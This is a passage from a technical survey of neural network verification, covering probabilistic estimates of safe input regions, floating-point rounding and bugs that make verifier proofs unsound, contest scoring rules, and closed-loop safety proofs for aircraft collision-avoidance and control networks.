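| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Another of the same size | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu 2_1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 27 s |
| ACAS Xu 4_9 | 5 | 601 | 99.62% | 99.85% (sampled) | 4 s |

Across all the networks tested, the boxes covered on average 1.27% less than the reference share. Even a small gap can be large compared with the unsafe part of the region. On ACAS Xu 2_1, 2.53% of the region lies outside the boxes but only 0.75% violates the property, so about 70% of what ε-ProVe leaves out is safe. The number of boxes and the running time also depend on how ε-ProVe chooses its cuts. Cutting this network's region along randomly chosen inputs produced more than 22,000 boxes and took over four minutes.

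The paper also proves a guarantee on how much of the safe set the boxes cover, but it doesn't apply to these experiments. The guarantee holds only if 1 − R is smaller than the share of the region in the smallest permitted box. Otherwise, ε-ProVe may declare a large box unsafe and lose a small safe pocket inside it. If each cut halves a box, 18 cuts leave 1/262,144 of the region, so R would have to exceed 99.9996%. The theorem also assumes that the safe set divides exactly into boxes, but the boundaries in a ReLU network are usually slanted.

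### Regions that are certain to be safe

The preimage of a set of outputs consists of all inputs that the network maps into that set. The safe part of an input region is the preimage of the permitted outputs within that region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linear bounds that verifiers such as CROWN already compute to construct an under-approximation, which lies inside this preimage, and an over-approximation, which contains it.

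In the two-neuron example, the upper bound on the output is x1 + 2. This is at most 1.5 when x1 ≤ −0.5, which proves 25% of the square safe. PREMAP then splits the problem by whether the first neuron is on or off and computes a new bound for each case. The bound is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 when the neuron is off and 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 when it is on. Together, these bounds prove 62.5% of the square safe. Splitting on the second neuron as well gives the exact answer, 85.9%.

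The lower bound on the output gives an upper bound on the safe share. With a slope of 1 for both neurons, the output is at least 2·x1, so every input with x1 above 0.75 violates the limit, and at most 87.5% of the input space is safe.

PREMAP picks its splits and slopes to increase the volume of the under-approximation or reduce that of the over-approximation, whereas an ordinary verifier picks them to improve its bound on the worst output. PREMAP estimates these volumes from random samples. A poor estimate makes the search less efficient, but every input in an under-approximation is still certain to satisfy the specification. The share of the region it covers is only an estimate, as Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. They add confidence intervals, most of them less than one percentage point wide. A strict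 proof that at least 90% of a region is safe would need the exact volume of the polyhedra, which takes a lot of computation.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) compared PREMAP with ε-ProVe and their own newer method, RF-ProVe, in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe trains many small decision trees on 20,000 random inputs, keeps the boxes in which every training input has the desired output, and retests them with new samples. The goal in both tasks below was to cover 90% of the preimage.

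| Task | Method | Regions | Preimage covered | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Aerospace control (Dubins rejoin) | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
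| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On the harder task, PREMAP took ten times as long as RF-ProVe because its results are certain, and it still fell short of the target. The retest is essential to RF-ProVe, because without it the share wrongly included on that task rose from 0.3% to 3.4%. However, RF-ProVe skips the retest for any box that already holds enough training inputs. Those inputs helped to choose the box, so the statistical formula, which assumes independent samples, doesn't strictly apply to them.

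Björklund and colleagues made PREMAP at least ten times as fast on control tasks and extended it to convolutional networks. Their version, PREMAP2, can estimate how often a sticker on a traffic sign would leave the network's label unchanged. The sticker patches measured 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in 32 × 32 images, so at most 108 colour values varied at once. The networks were small, for instance with three layers of 300 neurons. With a limit of ten minutes per image, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many of the non-trivial cases as the original.

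### Probabilistic hulls

Measuring safety by volume treats every input as equally likely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in each variable) and bound the probability of a safe output. They divide the input space into boxes, or "hulls", and use CROWN to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the variables are independent, the probability of a box is easy to calculate because it is the product of one probability per variable. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound, neither of which depends on sampling.

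The method uses sampling only to choose where to cut the input space into boxes. It always takes the undecided box with the highest probability and samples it, favouring samples whose outputs lie close to the safety limit. A regression tree fitted to these samples then places the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which leaves large boxes elsewhere.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, the two bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and was slower on every network. Basic branch and bound, which always cuts the longest side, did not finish on any of them within two hours.

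| ACAS Xu network | Hull bounds | Time | ProbStar bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.47% to 100.00% | 47 s | 93.37% to 99.72% | 316 s |
| 3-1 | 92.33% to 97.21% | 190 s | 91.39% to 96.95% | 274 s |
| 3-7 | 92.36% to 99.99% | 386 s | 91.16% to 99.77% | 465 s |

Only the lower bounds improved. ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks and tied on the ninth. On network 1-6, it showed that at least 0.28% of the probability is unsafe, while the hull method found practically no unsafe boxes. An engineer could run both methods and keep the better lower bound and the better upper bound. These figures aren't comparable with ε-ProVe's, because Li and colleagues count an input as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the *lowest* score and is therefore the advisory given.

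More inputs make the problem much harder. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 hidden neurons, the intervals were 8 to 65 points wide. A 65-point interval is of little use for deciding whether the controller is safe, although ProbStar's was wider, at 72 points.

### What a high share is worth

The violation rate, like a sampled range, depends on the assumed input distribution. In the two-neuron example with the limit of 1.5, it is 14.1% for uniform inputs. It falls to about 0.14% if both inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and rises to about 84% if the curve for x1 is instead centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

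In principle, an engineer can replace volume with a realistic input distribution. PREMAP2 accepts a weight for each input, and the hull method accepts any Gaussian. But the engineer has to know the distribution, and it may change after deployment. Estimates from weighted samples are also less precise if a few samples have most of the total weight, so Björklund and colleagues recommend checking how many equally weighted samples would give the same precision.

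For images, volume is almost meaningless as a measure of safety. If every pixel of an MNIST image can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted images form a box around the original. The boxes around all 70,000 MNIST images together fill at most about 10^(−543) of the space of possible images, so a network could be wrong everywhere in them and still be right on more than 99.9% of the total volume. Within a single box, 99.96% of the volume lies near the boundary, where at least one of the 784 pixels is within the last 1% of its permitted change. Marzari and colleagues left image data out of their experiments partly because regions of pixel space are hard to interpret.

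Even under the right input distribution, a network that is safe on 99.9% of inputs can fail often. A controller that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour, so a 0.1% failure rate means 36 unsafe commands an hour. Consecutive real inputs are also similar, so violations may come in a run as the system passes through an unsafe area. An adversary needs to find only one unsafe input to cause a violation.

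Supporters of these methods reply that knowing what share of the input space is safe helps engineers decide what to fix. Marzari and colleagues list model selection, training and runtime protection among the uses. Among the ACAS Xu networks that violate the same property, sampled violation rates ranged from about 0.15% to 2.8%, so engineers can rank networks that would otherwise all receive the same verdict, "violated". This ranking still doesn't measure how serious each violation is. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) addresses this by grouping outputs into levels. Stop signs and yield signs both belong to the group of safety-critical signs, so a vehicle whose network confuses them can still respond by slowing down. Confusing a stop sign with a speed-limit sign is a worse violation. Engineers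 could combine these levels with a measured share to learn both how often a network errs and how badly.

Knowing where violations occur lets developers retrain a network with examples drawn from a whole unsafe region instead of adding one counterexample at a time. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a training loop that does this for networks that certify the safety of a controlled system. The loop reduces the number of rounds of verification and retraining. Any change to the weights invalidates the old regions, so developers have to recompute them for the final network.

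The regions could also serve as runtime guards like those Grese and Pasareanu propose, with inputs outside them sent to a fallback. Without a guard, 0.75% of the input region violates the property on ACAS Xu 2_1, and ε-ProVe guarantees only that at most 0.5% of each accepted box does. The true figure is probably much lower, but guaranteeing 0.001% at the same confidence would take about 1.75 million samples per box instead of 3,500. A guard built on PREMAP's under-approximations would accept no violating inputs, but it would send more safe inputs to the fallback wherever PREMAP covers less of the preimage than ε-ProVe.

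## When a proved bound is wrong for the running network

A sound verifier proves a statement about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The network that runs in a car or an aircraft uses a processor that rounds almost every result. A proved bound can therefore be wrong in practice for three reasons:

- Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can push a bound past the true value.
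- The verifier may contain a programming error.
- The running network may produce outputs that the ideal network never does, in which case even a flawless proof about the ideal network doesn't cover them.

### How 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 can equal 0

Machine learning software typically uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The sum 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule rounds it down to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1.

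The order of the operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of terms, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

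Rounding can also break a bound in the two-neuron example, whose exact maximum is 2. Suppose the hidden layer runs in 32-bit arithmetic and the final addition in 64-bit. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.0000000745, the first sum rounds up to 1.00000012 and the second to 0.99999994, so the output is 2.00000006, which exceeds a limit of 2. If the final addition also runs in 32-bit arithmetic, the output rounds back to 2. The limit of 2.5 holds either way, because rounding changes this network's output by less than a millionth.

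### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding outward. It rounds the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up whenever that end isn't representable. The interval is then slightly wider but always contains the exact result.

Optimisation solvers are harder to protect against numerical errors. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploits such errors in a MILP solver. Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on that network. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on some form of optimisation, gave wrong results, but DeepPoly and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN did not. Sherlock's ranges carry the same risk because Sherlock also uses a MILP solver.

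Even if the verifier's arithmetic were perfect, the running network's outputs could still differ from the ideal network's. Szász and colleagues call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds are correct for the ideal network, and *practically sound* if they contain every output the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software. Outward rounding alone guarantees only theoretical soundness.

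The earlier sum shows the difference. If the verifier calculates 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 in that order, every step is exact and outward rounding returns the interval [1, 1]. If the deployed network adds 2^24 and 1 first, it outputs 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier used the network's order, it would round 2^24 + 1 outward to [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and return [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

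Szász and colleagues prove that a proved bound can be wrong for the running network under any fixed rounding mode if the deployed network may add its terms in any order. CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotope methods have the same problem, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to some form of interval arithmetic.

Interval arithmetic is practically sound if it copies the deployed network's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly. When the order can vary, the verifier must find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Adding the terms from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

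They then tested eight verifiers on an MNIST classifier to which they had added neurons that react to the precision or the order of the arithmetic. The modified network worked normally in some computing environments but mislabelled almost every image in others. One version, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11% one at a time.

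A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images. All eight verifiers passed the easiest of the four tests. Four of them (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN) failed a harder test based on the order of operations, and all eight failed both the hardest order test and the precision test. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the harder order test to luck, since some tools, for instance, compute wider intervals.

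The verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in the hardest order test. That behaviour is possible in principle, but it never appeared in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The precision failure is a more practical concern, because a user can easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then run it in 32-bit.

### Rounding in networks that nobody has tampered with

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose program Tobler and colleagues had proved correct with a proof assistant. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the running network, not from bugs or rounding in the certifier.

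Murray found such certificates for ordinary image classifiers, but only for tiny regions, with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors became about a million times larger, while their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier's results hardly changed, but the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

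In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from an earlier verification contest into C programs. They dropped two of the 208 specifications with known counterexamples because no counterexample worked on the translated network. For networks from a trusted source, rounding seems to matter mainly when a specification holds or fails by a very small amount. A buyer can't assume this about a network from someone with a reason to deceive them.

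### Programming errors and planted counterexamples

A wrong proof is hard to notice when nobody knows whether the property holds. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 contest. The α,β-CROWN team had contributed a set of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the specifications. The verifier Marabou reported proving all of them, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver Marabou used.

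Zhou and colleagues therefore built tests with known answers. They picked a point near the edge of an input region and trained a network to mislabel it by a small margin, while also training the network to resist attacks on the rest of the region. They planted ten such counterexamples in each of 26 small networks and kept the 206 that strong automated attacks could not find. The counterexamples had to be hard to find because many verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it succeeded, the run would end before reaching the code that produces proofs. Any proof that the network labels every point correctly in a region with one of these 206 counterexamples must be wrong.

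α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten false proofs when splitting on neurons, and somewhat fewer when cutting the input region. All of them concerned networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window across an image and outputs the mean of each window. Both tools use the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds, and it assumed that each window starts exactly where the previous one ends. In these networks that was not true. The library's developers corrected the error, and both tools adopted the fix. Before that, a user who checked one tool against the other could have seen them agree on a false proof.

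The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29 false proofs, 19 for vision transformers and 10 for a network with the smooth activation function tanh. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version and PyRAT produced no false proofs, but neither accepts the transformers. Producing no false proofs is also weak evidence of soundness, because a tool that runs out of time on every specification produces none either.

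The α,β-CROWN team has since submitted a version of SoundnessBench to the annual contest. According to the benchmark's public description in 2025, every specification was false, so a tool could have been right by never claiming a proof. In the 2026 description, that statement covers only some specifications.

### Deciding whether a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes some counterexamples doubtful, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 contest twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting near misses of up to a millionth. Errors increased for other tools as well as SobolBox. The table gives the number of wrong or unsupported verdicts for these other tools, along with the 2026 figures that Ladner and colleagues report under new rules.

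| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |

The tolerance added 51 errors for these tools in 2025, all of them "holds" verdicts that had counted as correct without it. NNV dropped from fifth to sixth place as a result. The counts don't show how many of the 51 proofs were wrong. In some cases the counterexample may be genuine for the ideal network but narrowly fail to violate the specification on the organisers' machine. In others the specification may hold, but by less than a millionth.

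Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 because, with a tolerance, one tool could prove the original specification while another "refuted" a relaxed version of it. Under the new rule, the input must lie in the region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and sort the result into one of three classes:

- If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" loses points.
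- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered "holds".
- Otherwise the counterexample is wrong.

Suppose the specification for the two-neuron example is y ≤ 2.00005, which is true. The point (1.0001, 0) gives an output of 2.0002, but it lies outside the square, so it is an incorrect counterexample. The point (1, 0) gives an output of 2, which is 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that submits (1, 0) as a counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that correctly answers "holds", so the rule can reward contradictory answers. Under this rule, a true proof is not penalized because of a borderline counterexample, but a false proof also goes unpenalized if nobody finds a clearer counterexample.

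Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors, so a borderline case might come out differently on another machine. Using a fixed set of software makes the ruling repeatable, which is enough for a contest.

Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong or unsupported verdicts in 2026, far more than any other tool. The published figures combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so NeuralSAT's 94 errors may include few false proofs.

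### Adding the rounding error to the proof

Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error and subtract it from the margin. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the margin between two labels changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If the margin at an input exceeds L·ε, the ideal network keeps its label everywhere within distance ε. A network that rounds has no useful constant of this kind, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs.

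Murray therefore keeps the ideal network's constant and requires

margin − L·ε − (E1 + E2) > 0,

where the margin is the one the running network produces. E1 limits how far rounding can shift the margin at the original input, and E2 does the same for every input within distance ε. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the running network to the ideal one at the original input, moves to the other input, and then returns to the running network.

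The certifier computes these limits layer by layer. If the values entering a layer are off by at most D, the values leaving it are off by at most αD + β, where α reflects how much the layer can amplify an error and β is the new rounding error it adds. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the total size of the products. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2^−24, so for a neuron with 3,072 inputs the new error is at most about 0.02% of that total.

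This limit holds regardless of the order in which the computer adds the products, so it avoids the problem that Szász and colleagues found in interval arithmetic. It still requires that the precision be known and that the activation function be computed without rounding, which rules out sigmoid and tanh.

The stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. Murray also tested a version that runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measured differences to tighten the limits.

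| Classifier | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
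| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of its inputs relative to ε. The bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the input values, while the change that the certificate has to cover grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input vector has a length of 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass classifier has the same design and loses little.

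The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2^−11 and the error limit for 3,072 inputs is about 350%. This is a serious gap because specialised processors often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

Checking one input takes milliseconds, but each network must be prepared first. For CIFAR-10, this preparation took tens of hours with exact fractions, until Murray cut it to minutes by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding errors. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, can also account for rounding in the running network, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers Murray tried.

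Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, though the checked version assumes one fixed order of addition. The certifier is a Python program that nobody has proved correct, so it may contain bugs.

### Verifying the network's code

Another approach is to verify the network's source code. C code specifies the type of each number and the order of operations, so a software verifier can account for the rounding that occurs. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so a proof that it never falls, though correct for the formula, would be wrong for the code.

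General software verifiers are not yet good enough for this work. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and established in advance whether each was safe. They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, an incorrect answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

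CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but got another 121 wrong. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, although they used it unchanged. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't conceal unsafe programs. The exception was PeSCo, which reported ten unsafe programs as safe. None of the tools could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

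The same C program can also behave differently on two systems, because C's standard mathematics library doesn't specify exactly how functions such as the exponential round their results. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions brought little improvement.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A "holds" verdict usually comes with no such evidence, so the user has to trust the whole verifier. Some verifiers can produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

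For branch and bound, such a proof could list the cases and give a short calculation for each. The two-neuron example needs three cases to prove that y ≤ 2.5:

- If both neurons are on, y = 2·x1. Doubling the condition x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If the first is on and the second off, y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If the first is off, y is at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

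The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the formulas and arithmetic are correct. It can do this in exact fractions, without retracing how the verifier found the numbers. If the checker is correct, the user no longer has to worry about rounding or programming errors in the verifier. The proof still describes the ideal network unless it also includes bounds like Murray's on the network's rounding error.

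The main drawback of a written proof is its size, which grows with the number of cases. α,β-CROWN needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases to verify the drone controller. Even at 100 bytes per case, a written proof would fill 110 gigabytes, and the checker would have to read all of it.

Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing proof-producing tool is tied to one verifier and can't be used to check the others. ACT has a less demanding safeguard, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the computed bounds. This can catch a faulty bound but can't prove that a bound is correct, and it didn't prevent ACT's errors in the 2026 contest. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a long-term goal for the contest.

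## From a bounded output to a safe system

Even a correct proof about the running network only bounds its outputs. Safety depends on the effects of those outputs, such as whether two aircraft stay apart. The bound ensures safety only if the specification expresses the hazard, the input region contains the inputs the network meets in use, and everything around the network behaves as the analyst's model assumes.

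The ten ACAS Xu properties express the hazard, a collision, only indirectly. One of them requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that this number is an artefact of the network's design, and that a better property would require the network to choose "clear of conflict". Even that property would cover only one decision, whereas a collision results from a series of decisions and from how both aircraft move between them.

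### Following the system through time

A controller works in a closed loop, where its command changes the state of the physical system and the new state becomes its next input. Closed-loop reachability follows this loop with sets instead of single values. The analyst starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network can give there, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system can reach before the next command. The analyst then repeats both calculations from the new set. Sherlock's output range for a controller bounds only the commands, and only for one pass through the loop.

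Each computed set is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from it, so errors accumulate. Suppose the two-neuron network controls a cart, with x1 as the cart's distance from its target and x2 fixed at 0. In each step the cart moves back by half the command, so x1 becomes x1 − y/2. For x1 between 0 and 1, y = 2·x1, so the cart reaches its target in one step and stays there. An analyst who keeps only the ranges [0, 1] for x1 and [0, 2] for y loses the fact that larger commands go with larger distances. The computed range for the new distance is therefore [−1, 1], and it widens by 1 with each further step, to [−2, 1] and then [−3, 1].

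Keeping the formula y = 2·x1 instead of the range removes the error here because the terms cancel. Cutting the starting set in half reduces the first result to [−0.5, 0.5]. Current tools use both methods. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, which describe the physical state with a polynomial plus an error interval.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 controlled systems, including a car that follows another, a quadrotor and several pendulums. Some systems have more than one version, for a total of 23 tasks.

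| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Together, the tools proved 14 tasks as specified and refuted seven, leaving two open. In one of the open tasks, a cart must balance a pole and hold it almost perfectly still from the eighth second to the tenth. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so an analysis must cover 500 commands without letting the error build up. CORA's 14 proofs include one for this task, but it holds only for starting ranges cut to 40% of their width in each of four variables, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

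The other open task is a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches. The craft behaves well in simulations, but the set CORA computes grows uncontrollably. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little room for error, since at one corner the craft already moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403.

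These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

Two of the tasks also show how much a verdict depends on the model around the network. A pendulum controller is meant to issue a command every 0.05 seconds and hold it until the next one. Three tools proved that it meets its specification. immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. (immrax's result for a satellite-style attitude controller is unclear, because the results table marks it as refuted and the text describes it as proved. The other three tools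 proved it.)

The second case is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The intruder starts about 130 feet below an aircraft that is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically if the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings them closest. The specification covers every possible sequence of choices, but the tools checked only these two fixed strategies, so even their proofs don't cover a pilot whose response changes from one second to the next.

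### A network that fails robustness checks and still avoids collisions

Irfan and colleagues checked their small-drone networks, built for a prototype of the system ACAS sXu, both for local robustness and in a closed loop. Every network failed the robustness check somewhere, but the team proved that in the closed loop a drone following the networks' advice would avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft.

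They adapted a method from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which works as follows:

1. Divide the space of encounters into small cells, and mark every cell in which an encounter could begin.
2. For each marked cell, use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give somewhere in it.
3. For each of those advisories, compute where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this area for the next round.
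4. Repeat until a collision cell is marked or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without containing a collision cell, the proof covers all future time, because further rounds would reproduce the same set. If a collision cell is marked, the system may still be safe, because the method treats an advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it. Irfan and colleagues got no proof with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million they proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same altitude.

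A failed robustness check does not necessarily mean that the network would allow a collision, because the check counts every departure from the expected advisory as an error. A weak turn in place of a strong one may still keep the aircraft far enough apart, and the network issues a new advisory a second later. Conversely, a network that always output "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust but would never prevent a collision.

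The two results do not cover the same inputs, though. The robustness check included drone speeds from 100 to 472 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. The closed-loop proof fixes them at 186 and 142, so it doesn't show that the failures found at other speeds are harmless. It also assumes exact position data, an intruder that flies straight, and a drone that turns immediately at exactly the modelled rate. For strong turns that rate is 3.5 degrees per second, although the advisory specifies 3.0.

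Irfan and colleagues then let both aircraft deviate from these turn rates and repeated the analysis, also applying it to the lookup table that the networks imitate. The figures are the horizontal separation they could guarantee, in feet:

| Deviation (degrees per second) | Network | Table | Network, same altitude from the start | Table, same altitude from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
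| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

For encounters that may begin at different altitudes, a deviation of 0.2 degrees per second is enough to make the proof fail. The networks usually do better than the table, which suggests that compressing the table did not make the system less safe. However, these results are guaranteed minimums, and a low one may come from a loose calculation rather than a dangerous encounter.

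### How far the assumptions can stretch

Julian and Kochenderfer had tested the same kind of relaxation on VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS, both modelled on early versions of ACAS X. In the strictest VerticalCAS model, a pilot told to climb accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared until the climb is fast enough, while the intruder flies level. Julian and Kochenderfer widened the range of permitted accelerations step by step and recorded the vertical separation they could guarantee at the moment the aircraft might meet.

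| Deviation (feet per second squared) | Guaranteed separation (feet) | Collision ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | yes |
| 2 | 215 | yes |
| 4 | 113 | yes |
| 5 | 101 | yes |
| 6 | 12 | no |

A deviation of 5 lets the pilot accelerate at anything from 7.2 to 17.2, so this proof covers quite sluggish responses, but not late ones. When the pilot could lag three seconds behind the advice, collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice. If the pilot climbed after being told to descend, the network switched to "climb" just as the pilot began to descend. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof without changing the network.

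The guarantee for HorizontalCAS was much more fragile. With the aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second, the analysis took 227 hours of processor time and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but when the range of turn rates was widened slightly, it found a collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give warnings more readily, which allowed a turn-rate deviation of 0.2 degrees per second but made alerts more frequent. They could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, or with an intruder as fast as the aircraft it approaches. In general, no advice can guarantee escape from an intruder that is at least as fast and agile and is trying to collide.

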